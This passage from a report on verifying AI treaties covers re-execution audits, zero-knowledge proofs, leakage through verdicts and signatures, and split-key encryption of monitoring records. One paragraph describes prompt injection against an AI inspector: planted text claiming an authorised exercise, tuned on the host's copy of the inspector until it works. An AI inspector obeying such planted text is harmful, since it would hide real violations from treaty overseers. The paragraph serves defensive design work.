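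In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its Gemini Flash Lite models without seeing its weights, using questions the company could not see. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own, on harmful content in a Singaporean context. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud.

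Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the extra computing, and say the main burden was legal agreements and code review. They also report that the model needed some proprietary Google code that the evaluators could not fully inspect, which AVERI accepted, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, and in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model. An inspectorate checking a hostile state could not accept this arrangement, even though an evaluator working with a cooperative company can.

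A state that owns the machine is much harder to defend against than a dishonest cloud employee. It can open the case, attach instruments to the wiring, measure tiny changes in power use and disturb the chip to make it misbehave. It can also buy the same chip in a shop and practise on it for years. One success may be enough, because an ordinary computer with a stolen signing key could attest that it was running the approved software, and the signature would be valid. Guards and cameras would make such attacks harder, but the inspectorate would then rely on the guards as much as on the chip. Cankaya adds that states are unlikely to trust a commercial manufacturer to resist foreign governments, or even its own.

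Still, this is the only option already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved. This option may be good enough between allies or as one layer among several.

### A neutral data centre

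Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified" data centre, which both sides have checked and which runs privacy-preserving computations for them. It would work with narrow-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. They think states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

One shared site would be easier to inspect and guard than an audit environment in every facility. Both sides could watch its construction, supply their own equipment and keep staff there permanently. But models and customer records would have to leave the host's premises. A site that received samples from many states would also be a very attractive target, unless it wiped its machines after every job.

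*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two arrangements that fall between a shared site and separate clusters. The host could rerun the job on its own machines inside an enclosure that the inspectorate controls, or the inspectorate could rerun it inside an enclosure that the host controls. In either case, one side controls the computer and the other controls what information leaves the enclosure.

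### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host proves mathematically that the model it committed to gave the recorded answer, and the inspectorate checks the proof without any of its machines handling the host's secrets. Both sides need to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it.

The difficulty is that the proofs take a lot of computing. ZKML, an early system, needed roughly an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights. In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single AI chip. These are old figures for small models, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) still called zkLLM the fastest existing system.

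Even at that speed, proofs are useful if inspectors check only a sample of requests. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip produces about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya imagines an operator with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day with a model of that size. If the operator set aside 100 chips for proofs and a day's sample contained no violations, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, which could still be nearly 5 million requests. For a model 100 times larger, he multiplies the computing time per proof by ten, based on how zkLLM's computing time grew across much smaller models, so that estimate is rough.

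These systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a company may consider a trade secret. They also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Putting Cankaya's imitation of chip rounding inside a proof might remove this mismatch, but he calls that an open and intricate problem.

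| Method | Who must be trusted | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit environment with three clusters | Each side's own simple computer, the optical parts and the guards | Perhaps three racks per site, plus guarding | Design, with some parts in prototype |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | Under 5% extra computing | On sale, and piloted with one secret model |
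| Neutral data centre | The joint overseers and the transport of secrets | A separate guarded site | Proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software | 803 chip-seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-weight model | Research systems for inference |

### When the rule needs judgment

Some checks, such as whether a model is on the approved list, have a definite answer, but others, such as whether a conversation about pesticides is really about nerve agents, may not. Simple keyword filters are easy to evade, and human readers would see the secrets the audit environment is meant to protect. Cankaya therefore suggests using language models as AI inspectors that read the records inside the audit environment and return a verdict.

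*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes one such system. An AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment, examines private files and answers a question about them with True, False, Unsure or Error. The auditor keeps nothing after the exchange, and all parties can read its source code. Cankaya thinks the same software could run in his audit environment, which would remove the need to trust the chip maker.

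He lists the accuracy of AI inspectors as an open research question. Accuracy matters a great deal because violations are rare. Suppose an AI inspector reads 10,000 records a day, one of which is a real violation. If it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent records, it will raise about ten false alarms a day and usually one true one. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, and following up each false alarm could expose an innocent customer's conversation. Anthropic was cautious with Clio, a tool that analyses how customers use its models and shows staff only general summaries. Cankaya notes that the company deliberately did not connect Clio to automatic enforcement.

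An AI inspector also reads text that the suspect may have written. A customer asking about weapons could add a paragraph saying that the conversation is an authorised safety exercise and that any inspector should mark it compliant. This trick, called *prompt injection*, is especially dangerous here because the host needs a copy of the inspector to check that it won't leak secrets, and can use that copy to test different wordings until one works. This is another reason to keep the records for later inspectors to read.

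The three clusters offer less protection on questions like these. If they all run the same AI inspector, a trick that fools one will fool all three, and they will agree on the wrong verdict. If each side brings its own inspector, the inspectors will sometimes disagree about honest borderline cases, and no verdict will be released. The two sides could agree on one inspector and permit it to answer "unsure", but they would need to decide how many unsure answers are too many.

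### Training is harder than inference

Most of these designs are for inference, where each question and answer is a convenient unit to check. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange updates for weeks, and little leaves the building until the end. Cankaya tested only inference and warns that training software can use atomic operations in several places, although leading developers prefer reproducible alternatives because they make training more stable.

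Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the most detailed plan for checking training runs. Before the run, the host commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of the model. During the run, it commits to intermediate results at every step, while taps record hashes of the traffic between machines. The inspectorate then picks a step at random, and the host reruns it and produces a zero-knowledge proof that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation agree with the commitments. The plan is conceivable only because the host proves small pieces. With existing methods, proving the whole run would add an estimated 500,000 times the computation used in training.

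The host would have to make its training exactly reproducible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. Larger models often need several chips to share the work of a single layer, and in that setup the current reproducible settings cut the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%. Avoiding this loss would require custom software. The host would also have to store the weights after each step. For a model with 405 billion weights, the last 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes, and checking an older step would mean replaying the run from a saved copy.

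They estimate the total burden on such a run at roughly 2% to 10% of its cost, excluding the work of generating the proofs, and expect a proof of concept within about 36 months. The plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are increasingly important at the frontier, so the plan would miss much of what leading developers now do.

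### What engineers have built

The field is small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed what to build first. They mostly agreed on an outline in which the host declares its work and the inspectorate checks it with added devices and a cluster that can release very little information. Cankaya described the development of demonstrations as still at a very early stage.

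Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is running a pilot. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a re-execution system with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses DiFR, a method that checks for a statistical match rather than an exact one, so the re-run doesn't have to reproduce the original perfectly. However, this still allows some of the discrepancies that worry Cankaya.

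Amodo also tracks the whole field's progress in a status report. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. It grades the security of the re-execution computers, the reporting of results, the checks on tap installation and physical security as "not on track". Attempts to break re-execution had not started. Lucid builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the grades are consistent with Cankaya's own list of unsolved problems.

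Lucid plans to install its equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The institute will decide how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan beforehand, and the results will be published even if the attacks succeed. The first version relies partly on trusted execution environments, and Lucid intends to add re-execution within the 18-month project. Lucid says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the hardest parts are handling so many devices and making sure each one is installed correctly.

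## What a verdict can still leak

Anyone who can influence a verdict can use it to send information. *Agentic Witnessing* allows four answers, so each verdict can carry at most 2 bits. An inspectorate that ran 1,000 audits a day at one site would receive at most 730,000 bits a year, or about 91 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights holds 8 trillion bits, even in a compact format with 8 bits per weight, so sending it out through verdicts would take about 11 million years.

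Small secrets are much less safe. An encryption key is often 256 bits long and would fit in 128 answers, which this site would produce in about three hours. A thief who had already copied the host's encrypted backups might need only that key to read them.

The 2-bit figure is a maximum that an attacker could reach only if all four answers were equally common. A host that saw a quarter of its audits end in "Error" would investigate. In normal operation, nearly every answer would be the same. If one audit in 1,000 found a violation and the rest were clean, a day's answers would carry about 11 bits on average. But an inspectorate that chooses its own questions can get close to one bit per answer without tampering.

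### Questions that close in on a secret

Suppose a host wants to hide how many chips it uses to train its newest model, and the inspectorate knows only that the number is below 102,400. The inspectorate asks whether the job uses more than 51,200 chips. If the answer is yes, it asks about 76,800, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to a range of 100 chips. Each question would look like a reasonable check on a computing limit.

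The method also works on customers' conversations if the inspectorate can choose which records an audit covers. It could ask whether any of 1,024 conversations mentions a particular company and, if only one does, find it in ten more questions by halving the set each time.

*Agentic Witnessing* calls an auditor misused in this way a "Boolean Oracle". Its example is a series of questions, one for each bit of a secret key, so 256 answers would reveal a 256-bit key. As a defence, the host limits each session to about 40 questions, which caps the leak at 80 bits and leaves 2^176 possible keys to try. But seven sessions would allow all 256 questions, so a treaty would need a limit for the whole year, or the whole life of the secret.

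A yearly limit on answers need not reduce the number of records checked, because one answer can cover many records. The inspectorate could ask whether all 1,000 records sampled that day were compliant. It would then receive at most 730 bits a year instead of 730,000. But a "no" would not identify the bad record. Finding a single bad record would take ten more questions, so the inspectorate would have to keep some of its allowance in reserve.

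The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how much the answer matters. A truthful reply to "Did this site do work for the intelligence service in March?" could do more harm than 80 bits about chip counts. A rival that suspected the host of using a particular training method could confirm it with one question. The host therefore needs a say in which questions are asked.

The strictest solution is a fixed list of questions. For example, the treaty could let the inspectorate ask whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations but not let it change the threshold. The inspectorate then couldn't narrow down the figure by repeatedly halving the range, because repeating the question about the same run would give the same answer. But if it heard about a new kind of weapons work, it would have to wait for the host to approve a new question, and a host with something to hide would delay. The two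 sides could compromise by letting the inspectorate choose a few questions of its own each year, but even 20 yes-or-no questions could narrow the range of a secret number about a millionfold.

### False alarms as a code

An inspectorate could also leak secrets through failed audits. Its own cluster in the audit environment can block a verdict by objecting to a correct result. Cankaya, citing work by Yen and Joye, notes that each deliberate fault can leak one bit. A dishonest cluster can leak more than that by choosing which audits to spoil.

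Suppose the two sides tolerate three false alarms in every 1,000 audits, because real equipment sometimes fails. The number of ways to choose three audits out of 1,000 is

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

Three false alarms can fall among 1,000 audits in about 166 million ways. This is a little more than 2^27, so their positions can encode about 27 bits. At 1,000 audits a day, the cluster could send a 256-bit key in ten days without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

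A lower limit on false alarms would greatly reduce how much information they could leak. Three in a year of 365,000 audits could encode only about 53 bits, compared with roughly 10,000 bits a year at three a day. But accidental faults might use up the yearly allowance within a week, and the two sides would then be investigating each other over a software bug. Cankaya wants them to test the system before deployment to find out which false alarms are typical. The measured rate would be a sensible starting point for the limit.

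The audit environment could instead report only how many audits failed that day. With at most three failures, that number carries 2 bits. But this would also help a host that used its own cluster to block guilty verdicts, because the inspectorate would see one fault in the daily count and not know which record to pursue. Automatic reruns seem a better first step, since most random faults would not recur and a dishonest host would have to block the verdict again.

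### Messages hidden in signatures

The inspectorate will want its equipment to sign each verdict so that the host cannot forge one. A signature is much longer than a two-bit verdict and looks random, which makes it a good place to hide a message. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while working on arms control.

Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Under the plan, described in Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and sign that single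 bit, and an American facility would forward the message to Moscow. The danger was that ten bits hidden in the message could identify any one of the 1,000 silos.

The United States never used the system. Some details are uncertain because the story rests largely on Simmons's own recollections. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) mentions a reader who doubts that the missiles were Minutemen, and adds that the US National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. The cryptographic discovery does not depend on these details. Simmons published it in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners whose letters pass through a warden.

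*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest case, a scheme in which every message has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts whichever form is sent and finds the message it expected. The recipient finds the same message but also notes which form arrived, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this hidden path the *subliminal channel*.

A toy signature scheme based on squaring shows how this can happen. Suppose a signature on the value 16 is valid if its square leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. Four numbers below 33 pass this test: 4, 7, 26 and 29. The signer can hide two bits in a valid signature by choosing which of the four to send.

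Real signature schemes can offer far more choice. The Digital Signature Algorithm, a common standard, uses a new random number for each signature. To hide ten bits, a device can try random numbers until ten agreed positions in the signature hold those bits. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer. A recipient who also knows the signing key can receive much more. In the schemes that Simmons analysed in 1985, the hidden message could be as long as the open one. By 1998 he put the potential capacity of the most popular schemes at a couple of hundred bits per signature. A verdict signed this way could carry 100 times as much hidden information as open information.

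The host's usual cross-check would miss this. The host can recompute a network tap's hashes, but it can't recompute a signature because it lacks the inspectorate's secret key.

Anderson's remedy is a deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. In the toy RSA example from the first section, 16 is the only number below 33 that passes the check for the value 4, so the signer cannot hide information in the choice of signature. The host can confirm this with the public key alone. Requiring the device to derive its "random" number by a fixed rule would not be enough, because the host could not check that it had done so. Some versions of RSA add random padding, and a treaty would have to exclude those.

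For now this defence places little burden on the inspectorate, but that could change with the move to post-quantum cryptography. ML-DSA, the main American standard for post-quantum signatures, allows many valid signatures on the same message, so an inspectorate that adopted it would have to deal with the subliminal channel again.

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed making the host country an "active warden" that alters messages as well as reading them. The recipient sends the signer random questions, and the signer's answers prove that the message is genuine. The host mixes its own random numbers into the questions and answers, which destroys nearly anything hidden in them but leaves the proof valid. The host still cannot forge a message. The signer can leak one bit by deliberately breaking off the exchange, but the host will notice.

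Desmedt's method has a serious drawback for settling disputes because the proof convinces only the recipient, and only at the time. The inspectorate could not use it years later to show a third party that a verdict was genuine. Desmedt also describes a version with lasting signatures but considers it less practical.

### Timing and physical signals

Information can also escape through a *side channel*, an unintended path such as the timing of a message or the radio waves a machine gives off. In tests of *Agentic Witnessing*, simple questions about a set of files took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer, and the slower ones mostly needed more searching. An inspectorate could learn something about the files from the delay. A dishonest device could also choose the delay to send extra information. If the recipient could tell 16 different delays apart, timing would add 4 bits to every 2-bit verdict.

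The paper suggests giving every answer the same delay, such as 20 minutes, though the prototype does not do this. Harder questions took about a minute each in the tests, so a session of 40 would take more than 13 hours instead of about 40 minutes. Releasing a day's verdicts together would also hide the timing of each one. The inspectorate might then learn of a violation a day late, which matters little for a training run that lasts weeks but could matter a lot if someone is designing a weapon. Cankaya suggests that the host's forwarding device could send messages in batches or at random times.

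Physical signals are harder to eliminate. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from MIRI, Cankaya's institute, argues for limiting how fast data can escape instead of trying to stop every leak. It proposes combining shielded enclosures, deliberate noise, sensors and surprise inspections. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers if the data centre can tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits a second. That estimate came from three weeks of research and has not had a real test.

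Such a limit makes sense against a host that wants to smuggle out the results of forbidden work, because a 70-billion-weight model would take more than three years to send at 5,000 bits a second. The same limit would be far too high for the audit environment, where the host fears that the inspectorate's own machines will be used to steal small secrets. That environment is so small that much stricter shielding could be affordable there.

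The table compares the four paths for a site with 1,000 audits a day and a trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight.

| Path | Most it could carry in a year | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with four possible answers | 91 kilobytes | 3 hours | 11 million years |
| Three false alarms per 1,000 audits | 1.2 kilobytes | 10 days | 800 million years |
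| 200 bits hidden in each signature | 9 megabytes | 3 minutes | 110,000 years |
| Physical leak of 5,000 bits a second | 20 gigabytes | 0.05 seconds | 51 years |

### What a stolen verdict archive reveals

A thief who stole only the verdicts would probably find a site, a date, a question, an answer and a signature in each entry. The number of entries alone could reveal how active the site is. If the inspectorate audits one record in 10,000, a site with 1,000 audits a day produces about 10 million records a day. A rival who saw the audits rise to 1,500 a day would learn that the host's activity had grown by half.

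The inspectorate could hide this by running the same number of audits at every site. It would still detect widespread violations almost as well, but each record at a busy site would be less likely to be selected, so a violation involving only a few records would be easier to hide.

The dates of the audits could also leak information. A gap might mean that the site had shut down, and a burst after months of routine audits would suggest that the inspectorate had become suspicious. If the thief worked for the host, the host could take the burst as a warning and destroy evidence. The inspectorate could run occasional bursts at random as decoys, but this would require extra computing and produce extra answers.

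A state planning to cheat would be interested in failures. It already receives the verdicts on its own sites, but the full archive would show which questions most often ended in "unsure" elsewhere, and it could design its violations to resemble those cases. Repeated faults at one site might also point to unreliable equipment that an attacker could exploit.

Some designs would put more than verdicts in the archive. Under *Agentic Witnessing*, the inspectorate also receives a report of the auditor's reasoning and the material it read, encrypted so that only the host can read the report. If the inspectorate stored those reports, a thief could copy them and wait until the encryption can be broken. Leaving them with the host would be safer, provided the inspectorate kept a hash of each one.

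The inspectorate could reduce what the archive reveals by deleting individual entries and keeping only monthly totals, but then it could no longer show whether it had audited a site in a particular week or what it had asked.

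## Encrypting records under keys split between host and inspectorate

An inspectorate can keep complete evidence that it cannot read on its own. It stores each record in encrypted form, called *ciphertext*, and shares control of the decryption key with another party.

No known published proposal for AI verification specifies split keys. Baker and colleagues come closest, with a design in which several parties pool encrypted data that only an agreed program can open. They add that a chosen inspectorate might take over the power to approve programs from the chip's manufacturer, but a single party would still hold that power. A designer therefore has to borrow from general cryptography and from nuclear inspectors' experience with keys.

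### Dividing a key into shares

A sensor at the facility, such as a network tap or a power meter, would immediately encrypt each record it produced under a new random key. Because each record would have its own key, the host and inspectorate could open one disputed record without opening the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes a system that encrypts video of each violent incident under a new 256-bit key, divides the key among several people and never stores it whole.

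The simplest way to divide a key between two holders is XOR, the operation used in the joint coin toss for the network gateway. It writes 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the key is 0101. The sensor picks a random number, 1100, and gives it to the host as one share. It then combines the key with 1100 and gives the result, 1001, to the inspectorate as the other share. Combining the two shares returns 0101. A thief with only 1001 learns nothing about the key, because every four-digit key is still possible, depending on the host's share. This scheme is called *2-of-2* because it takes both shares to recover the key.

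If either holder loses its share of a 2-of-2 key, the key cannot be recovered. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that can tolerate lost shares. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 42. The sensor picks a random slope, 15, and calculates points on the line 42 + 15x, dividing each result by 97 and keeping the remainder. At x = 1, 2 and 3 this gives 57, 72 and 87, and each of three holders receives one of these numbers. Any two holders can recover the secret. For example, the first and third holders' shares differ by 30 over two steps, so the slope is 15, and subtracting 15 from 57 gives 42.

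A holder with only the 57 cannot narrow the secret down at all, because each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. A secret of 10 would fit a slope of 47, and a secret of 90 would fit a slope of 64, because their sum, 154, leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 97. If the scheme used ordinary sums instead of remainders, and only positive slopes, the holder would know that the secret was below 57.

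This is a *2-of-3* scheme. To require three shares, the sensor would use a curve with an x² term instead of a line. Real systems use a much larger number than 97. The video system uses 2^521 − 1, which is bigger than any 256-bit key.

A dishonest holder can spoil the calculation by supplying a false share. If the first holder gave 60 instead of 57 and the second gave the correct 72, the calculation would produce a slope of 12 and a secret of 48. The record would not decrypt, and nobody could tell from the failure which holder had lied. Each holder should therefore receive commitments to the other holders' shares at the start, so it can recognise a false one.

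### Decrypting without assembling the key

When two holders combine their shares on one computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the key. The video system has this risk because it rebuilds the key before decrypting. *Threshold decryption* avoids it by having each holder do part of the decryption with its own share and pass on only the result. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) explains that the technique helps when people do not trust a single decryption device.

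A toy version shows how this works. Every number in it is the remainder after division by 23.

- The host picks a secret number, 3, and publishes 5^3, which is 10. The inspectorate picks 4 and publishes 5^4, which is 4. The product of the two published numbers is 17, and this becomes the joint public key.
- The sensor has encrypted a record under the key 9 and now has to lock that key. It picks a random number, 6, and stores two numbers beside the record. One is 5^6, which is 8. The other is 9 × 17^6, which is 16.
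- To open the record, the host computes 8^3, which is 6, and the inspectorate computes 8^4, which is 2. The product of these is 12. The record's key is the number that gives 16 when multiplied by 12, and that number is 9.

The private key that matches 17 is 3 + 4 = 7, but nobody calculates it. Opening this record does not help anyone open the next one, because the sensor picks a new random number for each record. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. A 2-of-3 version combines the same idea with Shamir's lines.

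Another advantage of the toy version is that nobody hands out the shares. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes Without the Assistance*, called all earlier schemes "autocratic" because each relied on one party that everybody trusted to choose the secret and distribute the shares. Rival states would struggle to find such a party, and it could keep a copy of the secret. *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes* describes a similar approach in which participants generate their own shares, provided they have secure channels to one another.

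Even without a dealer, the order in which the two sides publish their numbers matters. If the inspectorate waits until it has seen the host's 10, it can publish 12 instead of 4. The joint public key is then 5, or 5^1, so the inspectorate knows that the private key is 1 and can open every record alone. To prevent this, each side should commit to its number before seeing the other's.

A sensor supplied by the inspectorate could also leak records, by encrypting them under keys the inspectorate can predict. The host would not notice, because the ciphertext would still look random. For most AI monitoring data, the host already has the record, so the key need not be hidden from it. The host could therefore supply the sensor's random numbers, recompute each ciphertext and check that it matches what the sensor sent.

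Products that split keys between two parties already exist. *SplitKey* (Laud, Pankova and colleagues, 2026) describes two-party signing and decryption protocols planned for submission to NIST, the American standards agency. Most are designed for a user who protects their key share poorly and a server that checks who is making a request. A treaty would involve two well-defended states, but it would be wise to assume that one of them will be careless.

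### From creating shares to destroying them

Before monitoring starts, the host and the inspectorate could create a joint key for each site and each month, or 2,400 keys a year for 200 sites. Monthly keys make deletion easier, because destroying the shares of one key makes that site's records for that month unreadable without affecting any others. Each holder would keep its shares in hardware that is difficult to copy, with a backup in another building.

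To open a record, the inspectorate would submit a request giving the record's hash, the treaty rule in question and the program that would examine the record. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses a suitable arrangement called transparent decryption, which researchers have proposed for search warrants. The holders of the key shares use them only after checking that the request appears in a log. Each holder stores the latest root of the log's Merkle tree, so the holders would notice if anyone later removed an entry. The host could see from the log if the inspectorate began opening records in bulk, but not if two holders used their shares together without logging a request.

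The decrypted record should go into the audit environment rather than to an inspector's laptop. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a service that releases decryption keys only to programs named in an access policy. The policy also fixes each program's settings, and outsiders can trace each program to its published source code. The service runs in a trusted execution environment, which a hostile state might break. The paper warns that the length of the encrypted data and the timing of the programs can still reveal information.

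The procedure for changing the access rules needs as much care as the rules themselves. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes software for groups that run a shared service. By default, a majority of members can approve an action or rewrite the voting rules. Under a treaty with three key holders, that default would let the inspectorate and the third party remove the host's protections. A host would probably insist that such changes be unanimous.

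Holders should replace their shares regularly, and immediately if one goes missing, which they can do without re-encrypting anything. In the example with the secret 42, they would add the values of another line through zero, such as 20x, to their shares. The shares 57, 72 and 87 become 77, 15 and 50, which still give 42. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 57, and later the second holder's new one, 15, would calculate a secret of 2 instead of 42. The replacement only works if every holder erases its old share.

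When the retention period ends, the holders destroy their key shares. In a 2-of-2 scheme it is enough for one holder to do this, but in a 2-of-3 scheme at least two must. Unlike deleting the archive, destroying the shares also makes any stolen copies of the ciphertext unreadable. But nobody can prove that every copy of a share is gone, so the two sides might want to watch each other crush the hardware that stored them.

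### Lessons from nuclear inspectors' keys

The IAEA's experience shows that keys are hard to manage even when they aren't split. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes four generations of a device from Sandia National Laboratories that seals containers of nuclear material with a loop of optical fibre. The device alerts the inspectorate if someone breaks the seal.

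Technicians loaded the keys for the first generation of devices by hand, once into the device and once into the inspectorate's computers. Each device needed one key for encryption and another for signatures. The IAEA had 1,133 surveillance cameras in 2009, according to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Giving each one two keys would require 2,266 keys, and someone could steal any of them before it was loaded.

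The second-generation device created its own signing keys and sent the public key to the inspectorate over the facility's network. Since the operator controlled that network, it could have substituted its own public key and then forged messages that passed every check, although the device's encryption would have made this much harder. In the third generation, the inspectorate signed each device's public key in a secure place beforehand, so it could detect a substitution.

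Either side could defeat a split-key scheme by replacing the joint public key in a sensor with its own. If the host did this, the inspectorate would spend years collecting records that only the host could open, and might not find out until a dispute. If the inspectorate did, it could read every record on its own. Both sides would therefore need to check the public key inside each sensor and occasionally open a few harmless test records.

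In the fourth generation, the device and headquarters each generate half of the encryption key and exchange the halves. Both ends then hold the whole key, so it is not split between them. This method makes keys easy to change, so the inspectorate can give the operator an old key after checking the operator's declarations, while current data stays secret.

Each device erases its keys if somebody tries to open it. This is a sensible defence against thieves, but under a 2-of-2 scheme a clumsy repair could erase a share and make a month's evidence unreadable.

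Inspectorates sometimes share equipment with the facility's operator to save money and reduce disruption, but Tolk and Zendel (2009) describe drawbacks in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*. The equipment stays under seal, so the operator has to wait for an inspector before repairing it, and only the IAEA may install updates. Operators often ask why the agency does not trust them, but it has to assume that they might cheat with a government's help and that they know everything about the system except the passwords and keys. An encrypted store run jointly by an AI host and an inspectorate would probably cause similar arguments whenever a drive failed.

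Tolk and Zendel also explain why the IAEA withholds some readings until the operator has made its declaration. Every measurement contains some error, and an operator that knew the reading could adjust its declaration to hide a small loss of material within that error. Split keys could enforce the same order in an AI facility, because the inspectorate could refuse to help decrypt the readings from its own power meters until the host had declared what its chips were doing.

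Protecting keys can be expensive if designers don't plan for it early. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, report that one nuclear facility had long cables carrying unprotected sensor data, and workers later had to add several hundred metres of conduit that would show signs of tampering. Encrypting and signing data close to the sensor avoids most of this cost. Tolk and colleagues also say that every system needs a plan for restoring trust after a suspected breach. For split keys, the plan would have to specify who replaces the shares and which records the two sides should treat as exposed.

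### Two holders or three

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance a year of a breach that exposes its share, and that the breaches are independent. Suppose also that the thief already has the ciphertext. If the inspectorate holds the whole key, the chance that the thief can read the archive is 5% a year. If the thief needs the shares of both host and inspectorate, it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If any two of three holders are enough, it is

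3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.73%. The first term covers breaches of exactly two holders and the second covers breaches of all three.

These figures overstate the danger because they include years in which a thief breaks into the host. The host usually has the original records, so the thief could steal them there without using the archive. The table shows the figures without those years.

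| Who holds the key | Yearly chance that a thief can read the archive | Chance without a breach of the host | Can the host block an opening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate alone | 5% | 4.75% | No |
| Host and inspectorate, both needed | 0.25% | 0% | Yes |
| Any two of host, inspectorate and third party | 0.73% | 0.24% | No, if the other two agree |

The true figure is slightly above zero. If the host deletes its own records after 30 days, the archive may contain the only copy of older ones, so a thief who steals the host's key share could gain records the host no longer holds. A thief might also reach the host's key store without reaching its data.

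Holders must also replace their shares often. A holder with a 5% yearly risk of a breach has a 40% chance of at least one breach over ten years. If the holders never replaced their shares, thieves would have about a 16% chance of obtaining both the inspectorate's and the third party's shares in that time. If the holders replaced them every year, thieves would have to steal both in the same year, and the ten-year chance would fall to about 2.5%.

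The weakest part of the calculation is probably its assumption that the holders would be breached independently. They might buy the same security hardware, run the same operating system or employ the same contractor. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the archive would attack both holders, and an AI system that found a flaw in one could try it on the other within minutes. If the inspectorate and the third party had a 1% chance a year of both being breached through the same flaw, the 0.24% in the table would rise to about 1.2%. Cankaya wants separate suppliers and as little shared code as possible for the three clusters in his audit environment, and key holders should do the same.

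A 2-of-2 scheme has a serious flaw, even though it looks best in the table. A guilty host will refuse to use its share to decrypt the record that would prove its guilt, perhaps citing national security or claiming that a fire destroyed the share. An innocent host has little reason to refuse, so the scheme fails mainly when the inspectorate needs evidence of a violation. The treaty's rules on disputes determine what the inspectorate may conclude from a refusal.

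Because of this flaw, a 2-of-2 archive seems to add little to commitments. An inspectorate that holds only a hash also depends on the host's cooperation, and the hash is enough to show whether the host has altered the record. The ciphertext does remove one excuse for not producing old records, since a host might plausibly lose petabytes of data in a storage failure but can easily back up a 32-byte share. That benefit is modest given the work of storing and guarding a large encrypted archive.

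Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the inspectorate no longer needs the host's consent to open a record if the third party agrees to help. The host has to accept the risk that the two could conspire to read everything. The video system's designers regard access approved by enough members as a governance decision, not a failure of the cryptography. That may not reassure states, given how American intelligence used UNSCOM.

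### Choosing the third party

The third party must be able to resist pressure from both the host and the inspectorate, have excellent security, and exist for as long as the records do. Few candidates meet all these conditions.

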